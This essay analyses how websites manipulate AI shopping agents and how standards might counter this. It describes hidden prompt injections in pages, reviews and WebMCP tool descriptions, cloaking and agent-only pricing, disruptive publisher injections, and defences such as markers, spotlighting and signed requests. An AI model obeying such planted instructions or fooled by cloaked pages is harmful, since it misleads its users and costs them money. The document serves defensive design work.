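| Case | Same-content rule | Instruction ban | Deception ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for screen readers | Forbids them if read literally | Allows | Allows if accurate |
| Hidden text ordering a recommendation | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if the user gets a worse product |
| Visible note asking AI systems to check a date | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
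| Publisher's hidden text telling AI systems to stop reading | Forbids | Forbids | Usually allows, since it contains nothing false |
| Visible but fabricated "best of" article | Allows | Allows | Forbids if users lose by it |
| Higher price shown only to agents | Forbids | Allows | Unclear if the shop keeps quiet about the lower price |

Few people would object to the labels or the note about the date, and few would defend the hidden order. The instruction ban fits these judgments poorly because it forbids the helpful note. It also allows the fabricated article and the higher price, since neither tells an agent to do anything.

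The deception ban fits common sense best, but four of its six results depend on something an inspector must establish separately. For example, Germain's article was false and deceived AI systems, but a user who believed it lost nothing. A similar article about accounting software could have cost users money.

Drafters could narrow the instruction ban to instructions that a site hides from people. This would allow the note about the date and still prohibit the hidden order. Inspectors also wouldn't need to judge whether each piece of hidden text matters, because a site has little reason to put orders to an AI system in an honest screen-reader label. But the ban would still forbid the publisher's hidden text, which many site operators would defend.

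### Whether agents and people should get the same page

Suppose a user complains that an agent bought the wrong jacket. The developer opens the page and finds nothing odd. If the shop sends agents a different page, the developer can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the shop deceived it.

A participant in a 2025 W3C discussion argued that agents and people should get the same content because otherwise "we'll never be able to diagnose attempts to attack the agent". The remark appears in the draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), which are not a statement of W3C's position.

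Separate versions can also go wrong without any dishonesty. In November 2025, PPC Land reported that Lily Ray, a search marketing executive, had asked Google about sites making separate pages for language models. Fabrice Canel of Microsoft replied that site owners often neglect versions that people don't use, so these break without anyone noticing. He also said Microsoft would collect the ordinary pages anyway to check that the two versions matched, which would double the work. John Mueller of Google wondered why a company that had to make this check wouldn't just use the ordinary page. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare’s Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert* quotes both replies.

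The same article quotes the consultant Jono Alderson, who calls a machine-only page "a second candidate version of reality". An AI company then has to trust that version, check it against the original or ignore it.

Opponents of a strict rule can point out that the web already gives different people different content. Another participant in the W3C discussion cited alt-text, the written description of an image that a screen reader speaks aloud. A sighted person never sees it, but a shop that removed it to comply with a same-content rule would make its site worse for blind customers.

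Lighter pages also save money. In February 2026, Cloudflare introduced a feature that converts pages to Markdown, a simple text format with little code. When an agent indicates in its request that it prefers Markdown, Cloudflare fetches the ordinary page from the site, converts it and sends the agent the result. Cloudflare's own announcement took 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown, a cut of about 80 per cent.

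Automatic conversion should keep the two versions consistent, but a dishonest site can interfere with it. David McSweeney, a search consultant, showed that Cloudflare passed the request for Markdown on to the site, so a site could recognise the request and send Cloudflare a different page to convert. Search Engine Land notes that removing the preference for Markdown before the request reaches the site would prevent this. A site could still recognise the agent in other ways.

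Khodayari and colleagues' experiments suggest that lighter versions have both a benefit and a drawback for safety. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page supplied in several forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs with plain text but only 1.1 per cent with HTML, because the code often showed that the text was in a hidden part of the page. But HTML was too long for some models, and 20.3 per cent of HTML runs ended in an error, compared with 0.7 per cent for plain text.

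A version built from the displayed page did better overall. With it, the models followed the injection in 1.1 per cent of runs and failed in 3.5 per cent. The researchers didn't test Markdown, so its results could differ from those for plain text.

John Wilander suggested at the W3C that agents have their own interface, and WebMCP would provide something similar. An agent shopping for a jacket could call a product search function and get a list of jackets without seeing the shop's page, so the list can't match the page word for word.

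A same-content rule can allow all of this if it applies to substance and not form. The jacket's price, description, delivery charge and return terms would have to be the same in every version, but the site could leave out menus or supply the facts as a list. The rule could also require sites to let people request exactly what an agent received, so that errors can be traced. Cloudflare's feature already allows this, since anyone can request the Markdown version.

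Such a rule would still have borderline cases. For example, a site that converts its jacket page to text would have to decide whether a photograph of a worn zip is part of the page's substance.

### Publishers who tell AI systems to stay away

Many of the sites that hide instructions are trying to protect themselves. Khodayari and colleagues classed 4,093 of the injections as data protection and 3,096 as attempts to identify AI bots. Only 1,521 tried to manipulate reputations, for example by promoting a product. (One injection could belong to several classes.)

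Site owners who add text to protect data typically tell AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work. Those who want to identify bots often ask an AI reader to include a certain word in its answer. They can put this request in a sign-up form or a job application to find out whether a person filled it in.

Publishers can make a good case for adding a line of text to their pages to ask AI systems to leave. They pay to produce and host those pages, and they lose readers when an AI system uses the pages to answer questions. The established way to object is a robots.txt file, but AI crawlers often ignore it. Adding the line costs almost nothing and affects only systems that read the page. If the law lets publishers refuse automated visitors, it seems odd to forbid them from stating that refusal on the page.

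The publisher's text can also stop an agent whose user is entitled to read the page and may have no practical alternative. A participant at the W3C compared this with digital rights management, the technology that limits what buyers can do with films and e-books. Another participant pointed out that an accessibility agent may have to ignore a site's "sensitive data" labels to do what its user needs.

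Publishers' interests also conflict with users' in less obvious ways. One participant said a publisher that didn't want AI systems to read its site would label all its articles untrusted and all its advertisements trusted. He added that he had good reason to give people who use browser agents a bad experience.

iPullRank's *Quick Tip*, a post by a search marketing agency, recommends a method that contains no instructions. A site loads its most valuable content with a script that it blocks for certain AI crawlers. People and Google's search crawler get the full page, while the blocked crawlers never learn that anything is missing. A same-content rule would forbid this, although a publisher who turned the same crawlers away at the door would comply. An open refusal at least lets the agent tell its user that it couldn't read the page.

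Some sites go beyond refusing AI readers and try to disrupt them. Google found a site that sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources. Khodayari and colleagues found that more than half of the injections were meant to corrupt the output, for example by making the model produce random numbers. They class these injections as offensive, but many of the sites that use them also use injections to protect data. Disruptive text appeared on 1,864 of the 2,042 host names in the study and data-protection text on 1,795, so at least 1,617 had both.

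These defences don't work very well. Small models given plain text followed the injections in 8 per cent of runs, and larger models rarely did. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that current injections cause friction and disruption but give sites little control. Better agents will probably ignore them even more often, since training a model to resist hidden orders from scammers will also make it resist hidden orders from publishers.

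A fair rule could let a site refuse an agent but not take it over. A publisher could ask AI systems to stop reading or not to reuse the text, as long as people could find the request. It could not tell them to produce nonsense, give false information or visit a trap. Publishers would lose some leverage but have a stronger claim to something better in return. Khodayari and colleagues think that neither side is uniquely justified, and call for a machine-readable and enforceable way to state access preferences.

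The job application's word test is harder to classify. It does take over the agent's answer, and it may keep the user from getting a job. But the employer wants to know who wrote the application, and the applicant may be the one trying to deceive. Drafters would need an exception for tests like this, perhaps limited to forms that already say applicants must write their own answers.

### Charging agents more

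Suppose the outdoor shop charges people £85 for the jacket and agents £95. The user's limit is £100, so the agent buys the jacket without breaking any instruction, and the user never learns that they could have bought it themselves for £85.

In a W3C discussion, one participant asked why he wouldn't set a different price for agents. Another described how a shop could do it by marking the lower price unsafe for agents and offering them a "safe" button with a higher price. The second participant thought a large company would be embarrassed if caught, but could imagine small, unfamiliar shops trying it. The discussion shows that shops could have a motive, but neither participant gave a real example of a shop doing this.

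A shop could do this even if agents didn't identify themselves, since Kang and colleagues could recognise them by how they connected and behaved. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) tested seven agents in a similar way and detected all of them, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

The deception ban handles this case poorly because the shop really does charge agents £95. An inspector would have to argue that the shop misled the agent by not mentioning the £85 price. The same-content rule gives a clear answer if repeated visits show that agents consistently get the higher price.

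Charging agents and people different prices is not always unfair. Shops already give discounts to students and members, and an agent that never looks at advertisements may be a less profitable customer. If the shop tells everyone that agents pay £10 more, the user can decide whether the convenience is worth it. The rule could therefore allow different prices if both prices appear on both the agent's and the human's version of the page. This would also cover discounts for agents, so people who shop for themselves could see that they were paying more.

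### Why ordinary persuasion is the hardest case

Germain's article was easy to condemn because he had made up the contest. Most "best of" articles are harder to judge. Germain cites a study in which about 44 per cent of ChatGPT's answers drew on an article in which a company ranked itself above its competitors. Such an article is visible to everyone and contains no commands. Every fact in it may be true, and whether a product is the best is largely a matter of opinion.

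Germain's experiment doesn't show much about how well this works in a busy market, because no one else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists and one page could supply the whole answer. When a Business Insider reporter tried to take the title from him with a rival article, the AI system she was targeting still named Germain. He thinks this was because other sites had written about his claim by then. However, Gizmodo mentions commercial examples, including AI answers about hair transplant clinics and gold investments that came from promotional press releases.

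Agents can't ignore all promotional text, because some of it is useful. A participant at the W3C said that an agent planning a trip should notice an advertisement for a discounted flight but ignore one with a fake virus warning.

Another participant considered persuasion a separate and less serious problem, since persuading an agent to buy a more expensive sweater is less frightening than reading its user's email. This is a good reason to deal with data theft first, but small overcharges across many purchases could add up to a large loss.

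The rules for human customers generally forbid false claims but tolerate boasts, because shoppers expect sellers to praise their own goods. This reasoning is weaker when an agent reads the boast. Germain points out that someone who sees a flattering claim on his website can guess that he is biased. If an AI system repeats the claim as its own answer and the user doesn't open the source, the user has no reason to suspect bias, so the agent has to allow for it.

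People also differ in what persuades them, which limits how much any one sales technique can achieve. One participant at the W3C pointed out that this limit doesn't apply when many people use the same agent.

It is also hard to say what would mislead an ordinary agent. Claude didn't repeat Germain's claim when other systems did, and those systems later changed their answers. If the law depended on whether a page misled current agents, a developer could make the page illegal, or legal again, by updating its model. Developers whose agents were easily misled could also blame websites for the developers' own poor work.

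Drafters could avoid this by keeping the human standard for claims that people can read, so that a false contest or an invented study is forbidden whether it misleads a person or an agent. They could also ban techniques that sellers use because they sway agents but that would mean nothing to a person, such as repeating a phrase that a particular model overvalues. One W3C participant compared unsophisticated agents with children, which supports this approach because knowingly exploiting a child's inexperience is worse than boasting to an adult. The added rule would require evidence of what the seller knew, such as the tests it ran on agents before choosing its wording.

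This would still leave sellers free to choose flattering facts and put them in the best order. Agent developers are better placed to deal with that, for instance by having agents give little weight to rankings that list their own publisher first. Correcting individual answers won't be enough. Gizmodo found that Google had stopped naming Germain as a hot dog champion. But when Scientific American's interviewer searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, Google's AI answer repeated another claim he had made up.

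## Marking web content so that agents know what to trust

Site operators usually know which words on a page are their own, which came from customers and which are advertisements, but an agent has to guess. Standards bodies could let operators share this information through content markers, which are machine-readable labels that a site uses to declare what a piece of content is, who wrote it or how an agent should treat it. These labels would make honest sites safer to read, but dishonest sites could use them too, so an agent has to know which unchecked labels it can rely on.

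### What markers could cover

Two Google employees proposed a discussion at W3C's annual meeting in November 2025 about whether agents need their own labels. The discussion's description, W3C's *Semantics for the Agentic Web* (2025), suggested marking buttons that destroy something, so that an agent can tell "Archive" from "Delete Permanently". It also suggested marking user-generated content so that agents can take extra care with it. The table shows how the jacket shop might use these markers and three others.

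| Marker | Where the shop would put it | How an agent could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for agents | A plain list of sizes, prices and return terms | Read the list first, then check it against the ordinary page |
| Written by a visitor | Each customer review | Treat the text as an opinion and follow no instructions in it |
| Sensitive | The customer's saved address and card details | Keep them from the model unless the task needs them |
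| Advertisement | A banner for another company's boots | Give its claims less weight |
| Changes something if used | The Buy button | Ask the user before pressing it |

An agent's developer could pass these labels to the model along with the text, but the model might ignore them. The ordinary software around the model can act on them more reliably, for example by removing the card details before the model sees the page. Johann Hofmann of Google made a similar point on a Web Machine Learning Community Group call, according to the draft minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). He said such hints weren't meant for the model, and that software designed to rely less on the model could avoid showing it certain functions.

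Software can act on a label only if it receives the label. An agent working from a screenshot won't see a label in the page's HTML, and most text extractors would drop it. Putting the labels in ARIA, the HTML attributes that describe a page to screen readers, is appealing because many agents already read these attributes through the accessibility tree.

The community group decided against this. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), the minutes of a December call, records a consensus that sites might start writing ARIA labels for agents and make their pages worse for disabled people. W3C's *Action Semantics for Agents*, a proposal for a session in October 2026, reports that this is now happening, with several browser agents telling web developers to add ARIA labels for them. Since these labels override the visible text, a blind customer could hear a prompt for an AI system where the shop's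 button says "Buy".

### A review page with honest and dishonest markers

Suppose a jacket in an online shop has 40 reviews. One complains that the zip broke, and another contains an instruction to AI readers to recommend the jacket. If the shop is honest, it marks all 40 as written by visitors.

The agent can then treat the complaint as one person's opinion. It also has a good reason to ignore the instruction, since the text came from neither its user nor the shop. It still can't tell whether either reviewer bought the jacket or whether the zip broke. The shop's own description may also be inaccurate, even though it has no warning label.

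A dishonest shop could misuse the same markers, and its page would look just as carefully labelled to the agent. The agent can therefore rely only on conclusions that are safe whether or not the shop is honest.

| Part of the page | Honest shop | Dishonest shop | What the agent can safely do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise in the reviews | Marks customers' praise as visitor-written | Writes the praise itself and marks it as visitor-written | Follow no instructions in it, and look for opinions elsewhere |
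| Complaints about the zip | Marks them as visitor-written | Marks them as sensitive so that agents skip them | Tell the user that the shop has closed off some reviews |
| A paid "editor's choice" badge | Marks it as an advertisement | Leaves it unmarked | Treat unmarked praise as the seller's own claim |
| Buy button | Marks it as changing something | Marks it as changing nothing | Ask the user before pressing it |

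Labeling text as visitor-written lowers its authority, so the agent shouldn't follow instructions in it. But the label can also make praise look independent, which helps a shop that writes its own reviews. An agent can use the label as a reason to ignore instructions and still refuse to count 30 glowing reviews as the views of 30 customers.

### Why warnings are safer to accept than reassurances

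If an agent accepts a false warning, it will usually be too careful. It might ask its user an unnecessary question or give too little weight to a good description. If it accepts a false reassurance, it might spend money or reveal private data. Dishonest sites also have more to gain from reassurances, so they are most likely to fake these labels.

A cautious agent would start by assuming that everything on a page is untrusted and that any button could change something. A site's markers could make the agent more careful, but it would relax only with evidence that the site can't write itself, such as the user's permission or an outside check.

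How agents treat unlabeled text also matters, because if they were suspicious only of text labeled as visitor-written, a site could make a review more persuasive by removing the label.

Restrictions can also harm users by hiding information they want. An agent can still read a review marked for caution, but a label that bars the agent from reading it can keep the complaints about the zip from the user. The agent's software could respect the restriction and still report that the shop had closed off 12 of its 40 reviews. The user could then read those reviews or buy from another shop.

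Too many warnings can also make people careless. If a shop marks every button as risky, the agent will ask its user to confirm every step, and the user may start approving requests without reading them. A participant at W3C's November session on agentic browsing called this confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with relying on human approval. In the community group's May call, Benjamin VanderSloot worried that an abusive site could keep demanding the user's attention. Browsers could limit how often a site triggers such requests.

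Some researchers want reassurances that an agent can verify. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a content format with four levels of human supervision and a cryptographic record of where the content came from. A digital signature can show who signed a text and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, it would help an agent confirm that a review of a jacket came from a known testing laboratory. It wouldn't show that the laboratory tested the jacket properly, and a shop selling the jacket could sign false reviews as easily as true ones.

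### What search engines learned from labels

Search engines treat links to a page as a sign of its quality, so spammers once filled blog comments with links to their own sites. In 2005 Google introduced rel="nofollow", an attribute that a site adds to a link to ask search engines not to credit the linked page. Blog software could automatically add it to every link in a comment. In 2019 Google added rel="ugc" for links in user-generated content and rel="sponsored" for paid links.

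Search engines could accept nofollow without checking it because it only took credit away from links. A spammer couldn't remove it from the blog's page, and the blog gained little by using it falsely. Nofollow reduced the reward for comment spam but didn't end it, since people could still click the links.

Sites also applied nofollow very broadly. Wikipedia put it on its external links in 2007, including links to good sources as well as spam. Google originally ignored nofollow links when ranking pages, but in 2019 it began to treat the labels as hints so that it could still learn from those links. Agent developers could also treat warnings that cover an entire site as hints.

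A participant at W3C's session suggested nofollow as a loose precedent for agent markers. Nofollow labels only links, but an agent also reads the text around them. The related rel="ugc" value could not mark a review that contains a prompt injection but no link.

The keywords meta tag is a less encouraging precedent. In the 1990s, a site could list a page's topics in this tag, which visitors didn't see, and several search engines used the list to decide which searches the page matched. A jacket shop could add a rival's brand name or a popular but irrelevant phrase. This cost nothing and could bring in visitors, so many sites filled the tag with misleading words.

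Search engines could check the keywords meta tag only by reading the page, which left them little need for the tag. Google confirmed in 2009 that it didn't use the tag to rank web pages, so even an accurate tag didn't help an honest site in Google's results. Agent markers that raised a page's standing would invite abuse as the keywords tag did, especially if people couldn't see them.

### llms.txt

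In 2024, Jeremy Howard of the research company Answer.AI proposed llms.txt, a file that guides language models through a website. It is a Markdown file at a standard address that gives the site's name, a short summary and a list of links with descriptions. The jacket shop could use it to direct agents to its size guide and return terms. Unlike robots.txt, it is not meant to grant or refuse access.

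Some site owners clearly want AI systems to use llms.txt. One documentation page for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data, opens with an instruction to fetch the site's llms.txt file before exploring further (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An agent that reads this page may well follow the instruction, like an agent that came across the similar one Saxton found.

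It is much less clear that AI systems look for the file without such a prompt. John Mueller of Google wrote in April 2025 that no AI service he knew of had said it used llms.txt, and that site owners could see from their server logs that these services didn't even request it. That was one person's account, and it is now well over a year old. A site operator could get better evidence by putting a harmless fact only in llms.txt and asking different agents about it, since server logs record who fetched the file but not whether it affected an answer.

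Mueller compared llms.txt with the keywords meta tag, because both contain a site owner's claims about the site. The comparison is fair if an agent uses the file as evidence. A shop could list its flattering pages and leave out its complaints page, or write a summary that doesn't match what it sells. A false summary does much less damage if the agent uses the file only to find the return terms and then reads them on the ordinary page.

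### How WebMCP labels what a site can do

WebMCP is the proposed standard for offering functions, called tools, to agents. According to specification.website, a page registers a tool by giving the browser a name, a description, the inputs the tool accepts, some annotations and the code to run. The browser shows the tool to the agent. When the agent calls the tool, the code runs inside the page and returns a result.

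Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that site owners use three annotations, which are content markers for actions and results. It published this security guidance in June and updated it in September.

| Annotation | Example from the jacket shop | Intended effect | If the site misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Searching for jackets | The agent can better judge when to ask for confirmation | A tool that places an order could run without confirmation |
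| untrustedContentHint | Fetching customer reviews | The agent examines the result more carefully | If the site leaves it out, an injection in a review may look like the shop's own text |
| consequentialHint | Paying for a jacket | The agent or browser can ask the user first | If the site uses it everywhere, the user gets too many questions |

A tool can carry more than one annotation. Web Platform Tests' *WebMCP*, a set of tests that browser makers share, includes a tool with both readOnlyHint and untrustedContentHint. This combination would suit a tool that fetches reviews, since the tool changes nothing but may return a prompt injection.

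All three annotations depend on the site's honesty. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the specification's warning that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". In a W3C security discussion, Tom Jones asked for a separate layer that compares a tool's intent with its results. This layer could detect that a supposedly read-only tool had placed an order, but probably only after the order went through.

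Chrome for Developers (2026) also advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only annotation clearly states otherwise. This default is sensible for honest sites that forget to add annotations, but a dishonest site can easily avoid the confirmation by falsely marking a tool as read-only. An agent should confirm an order whenever the tool's name, its inputs or the user's task suggests that money is involved, whatever the annotation.

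MCP has similar annotations and is more explicit about their limits. Model Context Protocol (2026) says that every annotation is only a hint. By default, a tool with no annotations is assumed to be able to make changes, which may be destructive. The protocol also warns developers never to decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server. A company can choose which MCP servers its staff connect to, but a web agent may come across an unknown shop with every search. On the open web, the warning would therefore apply to most of the sites an agent visits.

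Tool descriptions can carry injections too, so just reading one puts an agent at risk. Chrome's guidance recommends checking descriptions before the agent runs any tool, and checking the results afterwards. It also recommends a separate model, called a critic, that compares a planned action with the user's request, usually without seeing the untrusted text.

Chrome recommends spotlighting for results labelled untrusted, which means changing the form of the text so that the model can recognise it as data. The agent's software can put special tags around the text, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can make the rest look trustworthy. The software can also encode the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This prevents the attacker from faking a tag but makes the text about a third longer. Chrome rates encoding as suitable for high-risk content,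 although the model still has to decode the text and could act on what it reads.

The same guidance includes a sample instruction for the model to treat everything WebMCP returns as strictly untrusted. An agent that follows it doesn't depend on the site to label reviews. The label can then serve as a request for additional checks, which is safer than using it to separate trusted content from untrusted content.

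A tool with an accurate read-only annotation can still be harmful. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides from Microsoft, gives the example of a tool that searches for dresses. One version asks for a size and a price, which is reasonable. Another also asks for the customer's age and location, and whether she is pregnant. The second version changes nothing on the site, but an agent that fills in every field gives the shop a profile of a customer who may not have logged in.

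Huang also describes a tool called "finalizeCart", which could either show the customer's basket or complete the purchase. If the agent guesses wrong, the shop and the agent's developer can each blame the other. Huang notes that this isn't really a security problem, but it is a good argument for markers. Even a skilled agent can't be certain which meaning the shop intended, but an honest shop could make it clear with one accurate label.

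### The W3C session of 12 November 2025

The debate about markers was already under way when W3C held its session on agentic browsing. Hofmann and Chris Fredrickson chaired the session, and W3C (2025) listed the session's goal as brainstorming and knowledge sharing. The draft minutes record only individuals' views.

Victor Huang proposed tracking where an agent's information came from, so that a site could, for example, stop an agent from using information from reddit.com there. Hofmann liked the idea and suggested that it might also let users stop information from reaching a particular site. Huang also proposed that the browser decide what the agent may take in.

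Tracking has an advantage over most markers, because the browser records which origin a page came from and the page can't change that record. But a customer's review on the jacket shop's page has the same origin as the shop's own text. The browser can't distinguish the two unless the shop marks the review or serves reviews from a different origin.

Another participant thought labels for sensitive content would work only if the browser also removed that content before the agent read it. AramZS, a developer for a publisher, objected that many site owners would use removal in ways nobody intended, and that this would "kill the entire idea". He also expected publishers to mark their articles untrusted and their advertisements trusted. However, he saw value in marking sensitive areas if agents were free to ignore the marks.

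His objection is strongest against markers that agents must obey. If a label could remove an article from every agent's view, publishers who lose readers to AI systems would have an obvious reason to put it on every article. An advisory label would give them less power. His point about advertisements shows why an agent should never accept a site's claim that its content is trustworthy.

A participant listed in the minutes as mnot defended hints. He argued that an attacker needs to find only one piece of sensitive content and will find it without help, while a defender has to protect every piece. For example, if a customer's account page shows a home address, past orders and card details, a thief who has misled the agent needs only the card details. The agent's software has to recognise all three, so accurate labels help it more than they help the thief.

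Another participant, dveditz, replied that a browser can't tell an honest site's hints from a malicious site's. In mnot's view this depended on the hint, and hints that steer agents away from content weren't a problem, but dveditz answered that they are when the user wants that content. Both points leave room for hints to play a limited role. A "sensitive" label on card details helps the user, while the same label on a page of complaints may help only the shop. The agent's software can distinguish some of these cases from the kind of content the label covers and what the user asked for.

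Gabriel Brito, by contrast, thought that much of the problem called for better-behaved agents. He compared using an agent with letting an untrusted person make decisions. Another participant preferred fixed limits in software. He was frustrated by the prospect of an endless contest between attackers and models, which he thought defenders would probably lose. Better agents would make bad labels less dangerous, but as Huang's "finalizeCart" example shows, even a very good agent sometimes needs a fact that only the site operator knows.

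### What W3C groups have done since

Most of the progress since then has been on WebMCP. In December 2025 the community group agreed to turn its explanation of the proposal into a draft specification. Huang estimated that the group had identified 70 to 80 per cent of the threats. The group also discussed VOIX, a research framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt that adds two HTML tags, one for actions agents can take and one for information they need. A few participants liked the second tag because it lets a site give agents only the necessary information.

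In May 2026 the group tried to agree on a label for risky actions. Hofmann favoured "reversible", noting that a person can undo an email draft but not a sent email. A calendar invitation was harder to classify, because the sender can cancel it but other people will already have seen it. Huang thought that an invitation could be both consequential and destructive, and that people might apply "consequential" too loosely. The group resolved only to identify use cases for hints, but by September Chrome's guidance was recommending consequentialHint to developers.

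Apple's WebKit team, which builds Safari's engine, formally opposed WebMCP in June. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the team's argument that sites should improve their HTML and ARIA so that users, assistive technology and agents all benefit. This could also help with trust, because a person may notice a false label if people and agents rely on the same one, whereas only an agent normally sees a WebMCP description. But shared labels also give sites a reason to write for agents at the expense of screen-reader users, which was the community group's concern about ARIA.

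Mozilla's position is less settled. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*, a personal blog post from mid-June, reported that a Mozilla reviewer had proposed a neutral stance. Farolino (2026), a WebMCP editor at Google, wrote in August that Mozilla agreed agents needed something beyond HTML and supported the version of WebMCP that uses JavaScript. His role gives him an interest in presenting the proposal as widely supported, but he also acknowledged that some members of W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews the design of new web features, would rather improve HTML.

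That group had still not given its verdict by 20 August, when the community group held the call recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). The privacy reviewers hadn't formally responded either, and the threat analysis was still a draft. The participants agreed to ask W3C's accessibility and internationalisation groups for reviews as well. Although WebMCP is already used in Chrome, an early draft of its specification, Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the standards track.

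Markers for ordinary web pages have advanced less. At the session planned for W3C's annual meeting in Dublin at the end of October 2026, participants will discuss whether HTML should distinguish harmless navigation from actions that change something, spend money or always require a human click. They will also discuss how browsers and agents should treat safety hints, given that careless or malicious sites can mislabel their controls. The session description doesn't include a label for visitor-written text, which the 2025 discussion had suggested and which the jacket shop would need for its reviews.

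## Whether agents must identify themselves, and when sites may refuse them

Agents learn about a site from its content markers, and honest site owners would like similar information about their visitors. If the jacket shop knows that a visitor is an agent and which company supplies it, the shop can send a lighter page, ask the customer to confirm an order, or contact the developer when the agent misbehaves. A dishonest shop could use the same information to choose which visitors see the false price.

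Franklin and colleagues include this kind of cloaking among the traps they describe. Kang and colleagues' classifier needed more than a few requests to recognise agents reliably, but if an agent identifies itself, the shop knows what it is before sending the first page. The shop also learns which developer's agent it is, and can choose the wording that works best on that developer's model.

Even so, honest sites probably gain more from identification than dishonest sites do. A determined cheat can build a classifier to detect agents, but most honest shops won't, so they must rely on weak clues. Anyone can copy the User-Agent, a line in each request that names the visitor's software. The visitor's network address is also a weak clue, because agents often run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company.

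Developers have reason to hesitate to identify their agents, because sites can easily block an agent that identifies itself. They will want to know when sites are allowed to refuse one.

### How a signed request works

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is writing a standard way for agents to identify themselves. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the group's main proposal, which uses digital signatures. The developer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. When an agent visits the jacket shop, the process goes like this:

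1. The developer has already published its public keys at a web address, normally a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The agent's software signs a short description of its request. This includes the shop's address, the place where the developer publishes its keys, the times when the signature starts and expires, and a code that identifies the key.
3. The software sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the keys.
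4. The shop fetches the keys, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature with the matching one.
5. If the signature is valid, the shop can link the request to the address of the keys. It then decides whether to serve the agent, slow it down or block it.

If an agent sends no signature, the shop can refuse the request and ask for one. A valid signature gives the shop only some of the information it wants.

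| What the shop may want to know | Does a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this the same agent service that came yesterday? | Yes, if the address of the keys is the same |
| Does the owner of the domain stand behind the key? | Yes, if the key is at the domain's fixed location |
| Is the company behind the agent honest? | No |
| Which customer sent the agent? | No |
| Did the customer approve this order? | No |
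| Is a visitor without a signature a person? | No |

Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature isn't evidence that the visitor is a machine or has something to hide. A developer with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. Sites may respond by distrusting unfamiliar addresses, which would make it harder for new developers to compete.

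Someone who captures a signed request may be able to reuse the signature. If it covers only the shop's address, it will work for any page or form on the site until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. The agent can limit the signature to a single page. It can also make the signature cover the contents of a form, but the draft doesn't require this, since most automated requests only fetch pages. This leaves a gap for orders, because the signature may not show which jacket the agent ordered.

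Stolen keys are another weakness. The developer can remove the matching public key from its list, but sites may keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the list.

Several large companies are involved in the work, including Cloudflare, where Meunier works, and Google, where Major works. *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog post, names an Amazon employee as a co-author of a companion draft on registries of agents, and reports that Cloudflare already verifies signatures for its customers. It also gives April 2026 as the group's target for submitting its specifications for approval, but Meunier and Major were still revising the proposal as an individual draft in August. The first version under the working group's name came out in September. That version is a work in progress that expires in March 2027 unless the group updates it, and no site or agent has to use it.

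### How sites tell agents what they allow

Signatures help a site recognise its visitors, but the site also has to state what they may do. The oldest way to do this is robots.txt, which dates from 1994 and can set different rules for different crawlers. Signatures could make these rules easier to enforce, because a site could check that a visitor using a permitted crawler's name comes from that crawler's domain.

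Compliance with robots.txt depends largely on whether the crawler's operator benefits from it. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's finding that the main search engines have consistently followed the file, while scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often ignore it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) instead says that most scrapers still respect it, but that early AI agents such as PerplexityBot did not. Both accounts group different kinds of visitor together, and a low compliance rate among crawlers that collect training data doesn't show how an agent acting for one user behaves. It is also unclear whether such an agent should obey a file written for crawlers.

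The IETF's AI Preferences working group deals with what AI companies do with content after collecting it. For example, a publisher could use such preferences to allow summaries but refuse training. This would help a newspaper more than the jacket shop, which cares mainly about what agents do on its site.

Marro and colleagues propose a file for that purpose, called agent-permissions.json. A site puts it at a fixed address and can link to a different version for a particular page. The file can contain three kinds of guidance:

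- **Rules for parts of a page.** The jacket shop could let agents use its search box, limit them to ten reviews an hour, and require a person's approval before they press "Buy".
- **General guidelines in ordinary language.** One of the paper's examples asks agents to add "_bot" to the username when they create an account.
- **Links to other interfaces.** If the shop has a direct connection for software, the file can tell agents where to find it.

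An agent can ignore all of this. Marro and colleagues hope many agents will comply if sites give them the chance, so sites can concentrate on blocking the rest. They don't expect every site to want this, especially sites that depend on people seeing their advertisements.

As with content markers, an agent can safely obey rules that only make it more careful. It should be wary of links to an interface that people never see, and of rules that keep agents away from a site's reviews and returns page.

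### Checking whether sites misuse identification

Sites will be less tempted to cloak if they expect checks. An inspector can enforce the same-content rule by fetching a shop's jacket page twice at about the same time, once as an identified agent and once as an ordinary shopper. The visits must be unannounced and come from varied network addresses, because a dishonest shop that recognises the inspector will serve the same content both times.

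Signatures make it harder for outsiders to check what sites serve to agents. An inspector can copy an agent's User-Agent but can't sign as the agent without its developer's private key. Developers would have to sign requests for inspectors or give them copies of what real agents received. The signed test visits would need to use the same key and address as normal traffic, or a site could recognise them.

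The shopper's version of the page is also hard to capture, because the site may recognise an automated browser. Volunteers who open the page in their own browsers would be more convincing.

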